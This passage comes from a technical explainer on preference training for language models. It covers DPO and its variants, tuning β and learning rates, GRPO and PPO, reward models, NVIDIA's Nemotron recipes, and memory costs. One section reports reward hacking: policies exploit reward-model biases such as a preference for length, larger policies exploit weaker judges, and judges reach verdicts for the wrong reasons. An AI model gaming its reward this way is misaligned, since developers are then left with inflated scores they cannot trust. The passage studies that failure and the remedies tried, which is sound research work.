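Dozens of variants followed, and most change only the loss. The table lists the best-known ones in the notation above, omitting optional weights.

| Method | Loss | Training data | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ( β(a − b) ) | Pairs | Yes |
| IPO | ( a − b − 1/(2β) )² | Pairs | Yes |
| KTO | 1 − σ( β(a − z) ) for a good answer, 1 − σ( β(z − b) ) for a bad one | Single answers, marked good or bad | Yes |
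| APO-Zero | σ(βb) − σ(βa) | Pairs | Yes |
| SimPO | −log σ( β(m_A − m_B) − γ ) | Pairs | No |
| ORPO | −m_A − λ · log σ( o_A − o_B ) | Pairs | No |

m is an answer's average log-probability per token, and o is its log-odds, log( p / (1 − p) ), where p = e^m. The symbols z, γ and λ are explained below.

**IPO** (identity preference optimisation) sets a target for the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' log-ratios. DPO has no such target when every label for a pair favours the same response, because a wider gap always lowers its loss a little further. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) summarises the case for IPO, which is that DPO overfits such one-sided preferences and in effect ignores the KL penalty. When β is 0.1, IPO's target is 5. A gap of 4 has a loss of 1 and a gap of 7 has a loss of 4, so training narrows a gap that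 exceeds the target. IPO controls only the gap, so log-ratios of +1 and −3 have the same loss as −2 and −6.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that even perfect training towards a fixed target leaves the rejected answer ahead if the reference model favours it by more than the target. For example, if the rejected answer's log-probability starts 8 higher than the chosen one's and the target is 5, it ends 3 higher.

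**KTO** (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) needs only a label for each answer, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down, which products can collect more easily than comparisons. It draws on Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In KTO that point is z, an estimate of how far the policy has moved from the reference model on average. The loss falls as a good answer's log-ratio rises above z or a bad answer's log-ratio falls below it. *MR-Align* (2025) describes KTO as robust to data with many more labels of one kind than the other, because good and bad answers have separate terms in the loss. *KTO* (2024) reports results as good as or better than those of methods that use pairs, but concludes that no single loss is best in every setting.

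**APO** (anchored preference optimisation) addresses a limit of preference pairs, which show which answer is better but not how good either one is. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) gives an example in which the chosen answers deserve 8 out of 10 and the rejected ones 6. A model that usually writes answers worth 5 should learn from the chosen answers, while a model that writes answers worth 9 should move away from both. The second case is common, since about 80% of UltraFeedback's chosen answers come from models that rank below Llama 3 8B Instruct. APO has a version for each case. APO-Zero pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down, each relative to its own starting probability. APO-Down lowers both answers, the rejected one more. APO-Zero distinguishes the two cases in the worked example, but with β at 0.1 the losses are −0.099 and −0.096, so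 the anchor is weak at first.

**SimPO** (simple preference optimisation) removes the reference model and corrects for length. A log-ratio in DPO is a sum over tokens, so raising the log-probability of every token by 0.01 adds 5 to the log-ratio of a 500-token answer but only 1 to that of a 100-token answer. If the chosen answers in a dataset tend to be longer, training can lower the loss by favouring features that correlate with length. SimPO instead uses the average log-probability per token and requires the chosen answer to exceed the rejected one by a margin γ.

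*SimPO* (2024) reports that its method beat rivals without exploiting response length. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a small test on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct in which SimPO won 63% of 224 comparisons with DPO and its answers were about 7% shorter. Developers can also keep the reference model and divide DPO's log-ratios by response length, as Liquid AI did for its LFM2 models in 2025.

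**ORPO** (odds ratio preference optimisation) merges preference training with SFT. The first term of its loss is ordinary SFT on the chosen answer. The second, weighted by λ, raises the odds of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. A developer can therefore train a base model into an assistant in one run. *ORPO* (2024) reports that a reward model scored the method's outputs higher than those of SFT and RLHF, and that the method's win rate against DPO grew with model size.

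Merging SFT and preference training into one stage does not seem to help. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback with one-stage ORPO and got a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. Running SFT first and then training on only the preference term raised this to 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%.

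### Do the differences survive equal tuning?

Researchers who propose a new loss have more reason to tune it well than to tune the losses they compare it with. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses more evenly. They started each from the same SFT models and tried at least six values of β and usually three or four learning rates, although they tried only one learning rate for SimPO in the tests on Llama 3.1 8B. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares more methods but leaves them at default settings. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows percentage scores for the losses described above.

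| Loss | Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | GSM8K, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, default settings | GSM8K, Qwen 2.5 7B, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 2.6 | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| DPO | 19.0 | 49.8 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 19.1 | 52.4 | 81.4 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 38.2 | 85.8 |
| ORPO | 20.9 | 53.9 | – |
| APO | 17.3 | 48.1 | – |
| KTO | – | 50.5 | 80.2 |

After tuning, DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, which compare the two answers in a pair, scored within 2.5 points of one another on Arena-Hard, and each score is uncertain by about two points either way. The four losses that score each answer separately, including APO-Zero, did worse, at 13.5 to 17.3. The same split appeared with Mistral 7B and, on mathematics, with Qwen 2.5 14B, but there was no clear split with Llama 3.2 3B. When that 3B model summarised Reddit posts, its summaries beat the reference summaries 87% to 93% of the time across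 all eight losses.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest an explanation for the split. A loss that scores answers separately keeps pushing chosen answers up and rejected ones down even when the model already orders them correctly, which uses capacity that could go to harder pairs. On easy tasks the model has capacity to spare, and on very hard ones neither kind of loss helps much. They did not test KTO, which also scores answers separately.

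Li's results partly agree, since none of the 19 other variants was significantly better than DPO at 1.5B after correction for multiple comparisons. ORPO came closest, with a lead of 4.1 points. SimPO was by far the worst of the 20 methods at 1.5B but the best of the five tested at 7B. Li attributes the reversal to model size, but the settings are reason enough to doubt the low score. Li used a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5, while *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a usual range of 2 to 8 for SimPO's β. With Li's values, the chosen answer reaches the required margin only when its tokens are on average about 150 times as probable as those of the rejected answer, compared with 1.3 times for a β of 2 and the same γ.

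Li's comparison has other limitations. A software bug gave many runs the same data order instead of random ones, although five methods kept the same ranking when rerun. Li trained the 7B models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Li also found that the choice of method hardly mattered outside the training task. Five methods whose GSM8K scores differed by 19 points scored within 0.54 points of one another on harder competition mathematics.

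Most of the differences between the leading losses therefore disappear when they are tuned equally. A developer with preference pairs can start with plain DPO, while one with only thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings has a practical reason to choose KTO. Lambert similarly concludes that the algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data.

### Choosing β, the learning rate and when to stop

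Later experiments contradict Rafailov and colleagues' claim that DPO needs no significant tuning. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6B to 14B, with many combinations of β and learning rate. At 4B, the best combination would beat the worst in about 84% of comparisons, and would beat the SFT model that training started from in about 73%. The worst combinations performed below that SFT model.

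β sets how far the policy can move before the loss stops pushing hard. For the weight on a pair to fall from 0.5 to 0.1, the gap between the log-ratios must reach 22 when β is 0.1, but 220 when β is 0.01. The best value varies a lot. In the tests by Gorbatovski and colleagues, it ranged from 0.003 to 0.1 for DPO, depending on the model and the task. Values also have different meanings in different losses. *ξ-DPO* (2026) points out that in SimPO, a pair with a per-token gap of 0.5 still affects training when β is 5 but has almost no effect when β is 10.

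Mahadik and colleagues found that choosing the settings with the lowest loss on held-out pairs works badly. On average, the chosen settings were about halfway between the best and the worst, and for the 0.6B model they were the worst of all for chat. The worked example suggests that this is because the loss measures only the gap between two given answers, whereas users see what the model writes itself. The loss also depends directly on β, so it is hard to compare across values of β.

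Copying settings from another project is also risky. The best settings for the 1.7B model were the worst of the nine shared combinations for the 4B model. At 8B and 14B, the best combination for Ai2's Olmo 3 preference data was the worst for UltraFeedback. The best settings also depend on the purpose, since the 4B model did best in chat with a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ but on tests with fixed answers at 2 × 10⁻⁶. Mahadik and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of these reversals may be chance, but the pattern is too broad for all of them to be.

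The choice of settings may matter less on narrow tasks. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found only modest differences between settings for a small model deciding whether two sentences were paraphrases. The chosen and rejected answers were the correct and incorrect labels, which leaves a model much less room to drift than open-ended chat does.

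Held-out loss is also a weak basis for early stopping, the practice of ending a run when that loss stops improving. Saving checkpoints and testing the answers they produce is safer. Mahadik and colleagues found that after about 30% of a run, the ranking of the settings already resembled the final one. The correlation was 0.85 or more for the three smaller models and 0.63 at 14B. A developer can therefore start several short runs and continue only the promising ones, but this comparison does not establish when to end a good run. In Ai2's work on Olmo 3, chat scores stopped improving while mathematics scores were still rising, which suggests that no single stopping point suits every skill.

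### Iterated DPO on fresh answers

Standard DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, often written by other models. Rafailov and colleagues originally had the SFT model write both answers, so the pairs would resemble what the policy produces. For public datasets, they suggested first running SFT on the chosen answers, which brings the reference model closer to the data. Either way, the pairs go out of date as training changes the policy, which may start to make mistakes that no rejected answer contains.

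Iterated DPO collects new preference pairs during training. The current model writes several answers to each prompt, and people, a reward model or an LLM judge choose between them. After a round of DPO on these pairs, the updated model writes the answers for the next round. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) compared this approach with DPO on a fixed dataset. The iterated version did better both when scored by a reward model that stood in for human judgement and in direct comparisons judged by GPT-4. It also generalised better to prompts from a different dataset. The models of 2023 were much weaker than today's, so the finding that iteration helped is more useful than the size of the gain.

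Meta used the approach on a large scale for Llama 3 in 2024, running six rounds of post-training. Each round used new preference labels and new SFT examples, and ended with DPO. The DPO pairs came mainly from the latest batches, which contained answers generated by the best models from earlier rounds. Meta paid people for the labels, which most open projects cannot afford to do six times. Labelling with a reward model or an LLM judge is cheaper, but it brings back some of the complexity that DPO was meant to remove, and the policy can learn to exploit the labelling model's errors.

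Recent open recipes use DPO in several ways. According to Lambert, SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3 both used it after SFT to improve reasoning, and Liquid AI used it with partly fresh data for LFM2. For Nemotron 3, NVIDIA combined DPO with a loss on single good or bad answers, using scores from a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before scoring. Lambert guesses that DPO helps most in recipes like Olmo's, which mix training data from many teacher models. He thinks it can produce a solid model, but that laboratories with enough engineers can get higher peak performance from other methods.

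## Reward models and online reinforcement learning

In online reinforcement learning, unlike in standard DPO, the policy generates new answers at every training step and a reward model scores them, as in the last stage of the InstructGPT recipe. The method depends on the reward model's scores staying reliable for answers unlike any that the labellers compared.

### One training step

Suppose the policy generates four answers to a prompt and an LLM judge scores them 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. A score of 0.6 means little on its own, because some prompts are easier than others. The algorithm therefore subtracts the expected score for the prompt from each answer's score, and the difference is that answer's advantage.

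PPO takes the expected score from its value model, which learns during training to predict the final score from a partly written answer. This lets PPO give each token its own advantage. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has no value model. It uses the average score of the N answers in the group:

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_N) / N

Here the average is 0.6, so the advantages are +0.3, 0, −0.1 and −0.2. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so GRPO reinforces a pointless sentence in the best answer as strongly as a useful sentence. Over many samples these errors tend to average out.

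The update makes the tokens of the first answer more likely and those of the third and fourth less likely. The second answer is exactly average and adds nothing to the update. To stop the policy from moving too far on one batch, PPO and GRPO maximise a clipped objective, averaged over tokens:

E[ min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ) ]

ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is often 0.2. Take a token in the best answer whose probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.13, so that ρ is 1.3. The objective counts 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36 instead of 1.3 × 0.3 = 0.39, and it stays at 0.36 if the probability rises further, so training has no reason to raise it more. Now suppose that a token in the worst answer has also become 30% more likely. The two values are −0.26 and −0.24,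 and the minimum is the unclipped −0.26, so training can still push the token back down.

Because ρ starts at 1, clipping has no effect unless a developer makes more than one update with the same answers. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used each batch for a single GRPO update. They point out that the proof behind PPO's correction for older answers assumes an advantage for each token, which GRPO doesn't have.

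If all four answers get the same score, whether 0.6 or 0.9, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. This happens often when a program marks answers only as right or wrong. Online DPO has the same problem because it needs a right answer and a wrong one to form a pair, and Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip roughly half of their mathematics problems in each batch.

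Many versions of GRPO also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the example this is 0.19, which turns the advantages into about +1.6, 0, −0.5 and −1.1. Scaling makes advantages comparable between prompts with large and small spreads in scores, but it can also magnify noise. Four answers with scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 would get advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, even though the judge gave them nearly the same score.

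### Scalar, generative and rubric rewards

InstructGPT uses a scalar reward model, which reads an answer and outputs one number. This is fast, but the model gives no reasons for its score and can easily learn to reward length or formatting that happened to go with good answers in its training data. Generative reward models are slower because they write out their reasoning before scoring, but NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which they generalised better than scalar models, reducing the risk of reward hacking.

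A rubric reward judges answers against a list of written criteria instead of asking which is better in general. Moonshot AI combined rubrics with self-critique to train Kimi K2, according to its 2025 technical report. K2 writes several answers to a prompt, then acts as a critic and compares them in pairs against the rubrics. Some rubrics cover general values such as clarity, some prohibit known tricks such as opening with praise for the user's question, and others, written by Moonshot's staff, cover particular kinds of request. Moonshot first used preference data to train K2 to judge answers during SFT. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the critic on tasks with checkable answers, hoping that better judgement there would carry over to tasks such as creative writing.

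A model can learn something from its own judgements, although a critic may share the blind spots of the policy it grades. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used an unmodified copy of Qwen3-8B to judge the answers of a Qwen3-8B policy. The policy's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 58.1. The gains came in chat and instruction following, while scores on the 2025 AIME problems fell from 67.6 to 64.8.

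### How good are public reward models?

Ai2's RewardBench (2024) was the first widely used test of reward models, and by 2025 the best ones were scoring close to the maximum. Its harder successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), uses 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. In most categories a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The table shows percentage scores for five of the leading systems in mid-2025.

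| Reward model | Average | Mathematics | Factuality | Safety | Precise instructions | Ties | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 77.6 | 84.6 | 96.7 | 66.3 | 81.2 | 98.4 |
| LMUnit, Qwen 2.5 72B | 82.1 | 72.7 | 87.2 | 91.3 | 54.4 | 90.1 | 96.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 79.5 | 89.8 | 75.5 | 88.1 | 61.9 | 81.1 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 as judge | 76.5 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 89.5 | 41.9 | 83.7 | 86.2 |
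| Ai2's own, Llama 3.1 70B | 76.1 | 69.9 | 81.3 | 88.4 | 41.9 | 88.3 | 86.5 |

"Focus" tests whether an answer stays on topic. "Ties" uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and penalises a reward model that strongly prefers red to green. A scalar model with 8 billion parameters came first overall, ahead of much larger general-purpose models, so an open project did not need a huge judge to get good scores. Following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, was the hardest category for all five models. Gemini did best in mathematics, where being able to solve the problem helps a model judge the answers.

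Newer models do better, though the figures are not directly comparable. Lai and colleagues turned the test into pairs, where guessing scores 50%. On these pairs, GPT-5 without extended reasoning scored 93.4% and the open-weight Qwen3-14B scored 87.9%. Most later benchmarks are specialised. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists one for long documents and another for individual users' preferences.

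### Does a higher score produce a better policy?

Benchmark scores are a good guide to choosing a reward model if a developer only wants to pick the best of several finished answers. Malik and colleagues had one model write 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, then used 113 reward models to choose among them. Scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the accuracy of those choices.

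The RewardBench 2 score was much less useful for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting each run from the same Tülu 3 8B SFT model, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but policies trained with reward models that scored between about 50 and 68 on RewardBench 2 all averaged around 60 on the nine benchmarks.

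Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. Malik and colleagues found that these had been trained from a different starting model than the policy, for example Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of Tülu 3, even though both descend from the same base model. Training the reward model on different prompts from those in the PPO run also hurt, but less. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model rather than download the finished reward model.

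The benchmarks of 2024 also predicted results after RLHF poorly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the best reward models, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to produce worse results after RLHF. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) introduces a test that predicts PPO results better than two earlier ones, but its rank correlation with those results is still only 0.37.

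Lai and colleagues show that reward models with similar benchmark scores can produce very different policies. They took two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores on three benchmarks differed by less than one point, and used each to train a Qwen3-8B policy under the same conditions. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the scores of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

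Their explanation is that RRM-32B often reached the right verdict for a bad reason. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One answer sympathises and gives a few bulleted tips, while the other lectures the user about the amygdala. A judge that chooses the first answer because it has bullet points is right about this pair, but a model trained against that judge will learn to produce bullet points instead of sympathy. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and checked the judges' reasons against it. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on reasons that did not match the reference, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

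They then counted a verdict as correct only if its reasons were also sound. Ordinary accuracy correlated with the quality of the trained policies at only 0.22 to 0.38, and this stricter score at 0.92 to 0.96. The contrast depends heavily on the one run that collapsed. For the other six reward models, the correlations are 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. Checking the reasons therefore seems most useful for spotting a judge that will ruin a run, and six or seven reward models are too few for firm conclusions about the rest.

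### NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family

NVIDIA has published an unusually detailed account of RLHF with a generative reward model, in three stages between late 2025 and 2026. For the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano, it trained Alibaba's much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking as the reward model, using data from HelpSteer3, Arena votes that allow commercial use, and synthetic safety examples.

The reward model reads a conversation and two candidate answers, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, and outputs three numbers. It rates the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair from 1 (the first answer is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). NVIDIA trained it with GRPO, using this reward:

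R = −10·F − |P_1 − G_1| − |P_2 − G_2| − |P_r − G_r|

F is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. P stands for the predictions and G for the labels, with subscripts for the two helpfulness ratings and the ranking. If the labels are 4, 2 and 2 and the model predicts 4, 3 and 3, the reward is −2. The formula gives partial credit for near misses, unlike a simple right-or-wrong reward. It does not check the reasoning, so the fault that Lai and colleagues found could still occur. NVIDIA also included every pair in both orders, so that the reward model would not learn to favour whichever answer comes first.

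During RLHF, Nano generated 16 answers to each prompt. NVIDIA arranged the answers in a circle and compared each one with the next, which takes 16 judgements instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each answer appears once in first position and once in second, and its base reward is the average of its two helpfulness ratings. If both answers in a pair get the same rating, the ranking breaks the tie. For example, if both answers are rated 4 and the ranking is 2, the first gains 3.5 − 2 = 1.5 points and the second loses 1.5, giving 5.5 and 2.5.

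**Controlling length.** Nano's outputs soon grew longer. Most of the extra text was in the reasoning, which the reward model never saw, so the policy was not padding its answers to impress the judge. Longer reasoning probably helped a little, but NVIDIA considered most of it unnecessary for ordinary chat. It therefore gave each answer a length weight within its group:

w_i = 1 − (ℓ_i − ℓ_min) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_min)

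ℓ_i is the length of the answer's reasoning, and ℓ_min and ℓ_max are the shortest and longest in the group. NVIDIA subtracted the group's average weight, multiplied the result by 0.5 and added it to the reward. If three answers have 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens of reasoning, their weights are 1, 0.5 and 0 and the adjustments are +0.25, 0 and −0.25. A second adjustment of the same kind applied to the length of the final answer.

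The shortest reasoning and the shortest final answer in each group could earn another 0.5 points each, but only if the answer's quality was at or above the group's 80th percentile. This condition prevents the bonus from rewarding short, bad answers. NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy. One weakness is that the formula always separates the shortest and longest answers by 0.5 points, even if their lengths differ by only a few tokens.

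**A larger reward model.** NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger, more capable policies exploited the reward model's weaknesses more, especially when the reward model was smaller than the policy. For Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, NVIDIA therefore built a new reward model from Ultra after SFT and trained it on more data. This also gave the policy and the reward model the same starting point, as Malik and colleagues recommend. The new reward model can follow written principles. After each of several rounds of RLHF, NVIDIA looked for weaknesses and changed the principles and prompts for the next round without retraining the reward model.

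For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA used RLHF to train a separate alignment teacher specialised in chat, then distilled its skills into the main model. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two changes to the reward. The first replaced the circle of comparisons with a fixed reference. The reward model compares every answer from the policy with the same answer from Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B. In a circle, a mediocre answer may be rated too highly because its two neighbours are worse. A fixed reference removes this dependence on neighbours, though it may separate the 16 answers less well once the policy beats Gemma easily.

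The second change concerns the rubrics. Ultra's reward model rated an answer on each principle and then gave an overall verdict, which alone counted as the reward. The new version averages the separate ratings. An answer rated 5, 5 and 2 now gets a 4, whereas the 2 could have had no effect on an overall verdict or determined it entirely. NVIDIA also penalised the reward model itself for long reasoning, which made training substantially faster.

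The results depend on who is judging. On NVIDIA's internal chat benchmark, where Gemini 3.1 Pro compares answers, the finished Nemotron 3.5 Super won 52.7% of the time and Ultra 34.3%. On Arena, where people vote, the two were level after a correction for style, with ratings of 1420 ± 12 and 1426 ± 7. Without the correction, Ultra led by 32 points, so voters would choose it about 55% of the time. Super's Arena figures are preliminary, but a tie with a model that uses more than four times as many parameters per token is a good result. NVIDIA also used an internal chat benchmark to track the teacher's progress, so the human votes are better evidence of how much chat quality improved.

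### Reward hacking and the remedies tried

The best policy from the previous section multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), so small errors in the reward model can matter a lot. If the reward model overrates one kind of answer by 1 point, the best policy makes that kind e^(1/β) times more likely, relative to others, than it should be. This factor is about 7 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Real training runs stop long before this optimum, but the errors matter more the longer training continues and the weaker the KL penalty is. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

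Lanchantin and colleagues measured the side effects of training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with online DPO on chat prompts alone. They used Athene-RM-8B, a public scalar reward model known to score long answers higher. The trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 27.3% to 83.1%, while its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Its answers also kept getting longer. Some of the loss in mathematics may be ordinary forgetting, since the training data contained few such problems. To account for length, they divided the reward by answer length when choosing which checkpoint to keep. This takes little compute but does not change what the policy learns during the run.

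Reward models can also learn shortcuts during their own training. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B as a judge with reinforcement learning, first rewarding it only for correct verdicts. Its accuracy rose slightly, but more of its correct verdicts rested on the wrong reasons. They then trained another copy, rewarding it only if its verdict was correct and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, confirmed that its reasons matched those of Gemini 3 Pro. The table shows how each judge performed on HelpSteer3 and how well a Qwen3-8B policy performed after training with that judge.

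| Judge | Accuracy | Correct verdicts with wrong reasons | Policy average | AIME 2025 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before RLHF) | – | – | 53.9 | 67.6 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, no extra training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 | 64.1 | 51.0 |
| Trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 | 64.8 | 55.9 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 | 67.2 | 60.2 |

The last judge produced the best chat scores and avoided nearly all the loss in mathematics. Training on verdicts alone added 0.3 points to the policy's average, and with an 8B judge it lowered the average by 0.5. An open project that uses this remedy depends on a proprietary model for its reference explanations, although HelpSteer3's annotators also wrote reasons for their choices, which can serve as raw material for such explanations.

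Developers can also test a reward model for shortcuts before using it. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes one such test, RM-Bench, which pairs a strong answer containing a planted error with a weaker answer in a more polished style. NVIDIA used RM-Bench to track the training of Nano's reward model. None of these measures removes the problem, and NVIDIA notes that "substantial failure cases still remain" even with generative reward models that reason.

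### When online training beats DPO

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ai2, 2024) compared the two methods on the same preference datasets. DPO needed less computation, ran faster and was easier to implement, while PPO had the advantage of learning from the policy's current answers. *Humanline* (2025) cites this as one of several comparisons in which online training achieved better peak performance but required more computation and was less stable. It also cites evidence that PPO performs about as well as DPO when both use a fixed set of answers, which suggests that the gain comes more from training on fresh answers than from the algorithm.

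Lanchantin and colleagues tested this directly by training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varying only how often the model generated new answers. In the offline runs, the starting model generated all the answers before training began. In the others, they replaced the model generating the answers with an updated copy after every 100, 10 or 5 updates, or after each one. They also ran GRPO with new answers at each update. They trained one set of models on mathematics, using a program to check the results, and another on chat, using the reward model Athene-RM-8B. For the results in the table, GPT-4 judged the AlpacaEval 2 answers and GPT-4o judged the Arena-Hard answers.

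| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new writer every 100 updates | 58.9 | – | – |
| DPO, new writer every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new writer every 5 updates | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, new writer every update | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, new writer every update | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

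Offline DPO was clearly worst in all three tests, even though its training answers had come from the model itself. In mathematics, updating the model that generates the answers every 100 steps gave the full benefit. Chat needed more frequent updates, and updating only every 100 steps made training unstable. GRPO and online DPO performed about equally, since each scored higher on one chat test and their mathematics scores differed by less than the margin of error.

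Online DPO suits projects with little hardware because it trains on only two answers per prompt, while GRPO uses the whole group. If there is a gap between updates, separate machines can also write the next answers in parallel. In mathematics, however, answers could suddenly become very short and worse unless the reference model was also updated during the run.

These results look inconsistent with those of Malik and colleagues, whose best PPO runs did only slightly better than the 60.3 that Tülu 3 8B reached with ordinary DPO on the same preference data, even though they picked the best PPO checkpoint from several settings. Different tests probably explain much of the disagreement. Lanchantin and colleagues tested mathematics after training on mathematics, and chat after training on chat with a reward model that favoured long answers, which may have raised the judges' scores. Malik and colleagues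 averaged nine tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and other skills, which preference training affects less directly. Tülu 3's preference data also came from many different models, so its DPO run could learn from answers better than its own.

Theory also doesn't establish which method is generally best. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a small case in which RLHF with a reward model and offline DPO perform equally well, while online DPO outperforms both. This proves that the ranking can occur, but not that it is common.

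On this evidence, online training is worthwhile when a developer wants to improve a specific skill and has a scoring method that is hard to exploit, such as a program that checks mathematics. For general chat, the gains on automatic tests are large, but some may come from biases shared by the reward model and the judge. Offline DPO remains a reasonable choice for broad improvement from a good, varied dataset, and a developer who already has it running can try generating fresh answers every ten updates before building a full reinforcement learning system. Lanchantin and colleagues and Malik and colleagues all worked with models of about 8 billion parameters. NVIDIA's experience with Ultra suggests that larger policies need better reward models, so the balance between online and offline training may differ at that scale.

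## Memory, compute and cost

DPO needs less hardware than PPO or GRPO because it keeps fewer models in memory and doesn't generate answers during training. Generating answers usually takes far more computing time than updating the policy.

### Memory for a 7B model

A frozen model needs memory only for its weights. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, a reference model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 GB. Training takes much more because it also requires storing a gradient and the optimiser's running averages for every weight, often at higher precision (Thinking Machines Lab, *LoRA Without Regret*, 2025). A common arrangement uses 16 bytes per trained parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a 32-bit copy of the weight that preserves small updates, and 8 for the two running averages in Adam, the usual optimiser. Training a 7B model this way therefore takes 112 GB.

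If every model in the run has 7 billion parameters, PPO needs 252 GB: 112 GB each for the policy and the value model, and 14 GB each for the reference and reward models. GRPO has no value model, so it needs 140 GB. DPO has no reward model either and needs 126 GB. In DPO, the reference model's probabilities for the training answers never change, so a developer can calculate them once, save them and unload the model, which reduces the total to 112 GB. GRPO also needs only 112 GB if a program checks the answers in place of the reward model and the developer drops the KL penalty, which removes the need for a reference model. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the penalty for Olmo 3 and report that training stayed stable.

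These totals leave out generation and activations, the intermediate results that training stores for every token. With long answers, activations can take more memory than the weights. *From Base to Reasoning Model*, by Siri, describes post-training a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on one machine with eight 40 GB GPUs. Siri followed the recipe for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 but had to cut the maximum length in preference training from about 24,000 tokens to 8,192, and attributes this to the extra copy of the model that DPO needs. That copy takes only 2 or 3 GB, so the models' outputs are a more likely cause. For every token, Llama 3.2 computes a score for each of about 128,000 vocabulary entries. At 4 bytes per score, one answer of 24,576 tokens takes 12.6 GB. DPO needs scores from two models for each of two answers, and they are all held in memory together unless the software processes them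 in smaller pieces.

Because of the shorter limit, Siri also had to drop the long examples, which left mostly short ones about following instructions. Siri suspects this is why the model improved at following precise instructions but not at harder reasoning.

### LoRA and quantisation

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each weight matrix W and adds a small trained correction:

W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

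A has r rows and B has r columns, where the rank r is a small number the developer chooses. The constant α scales the correction. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the rank is 16, A and B together have 131,072 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in W. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before.

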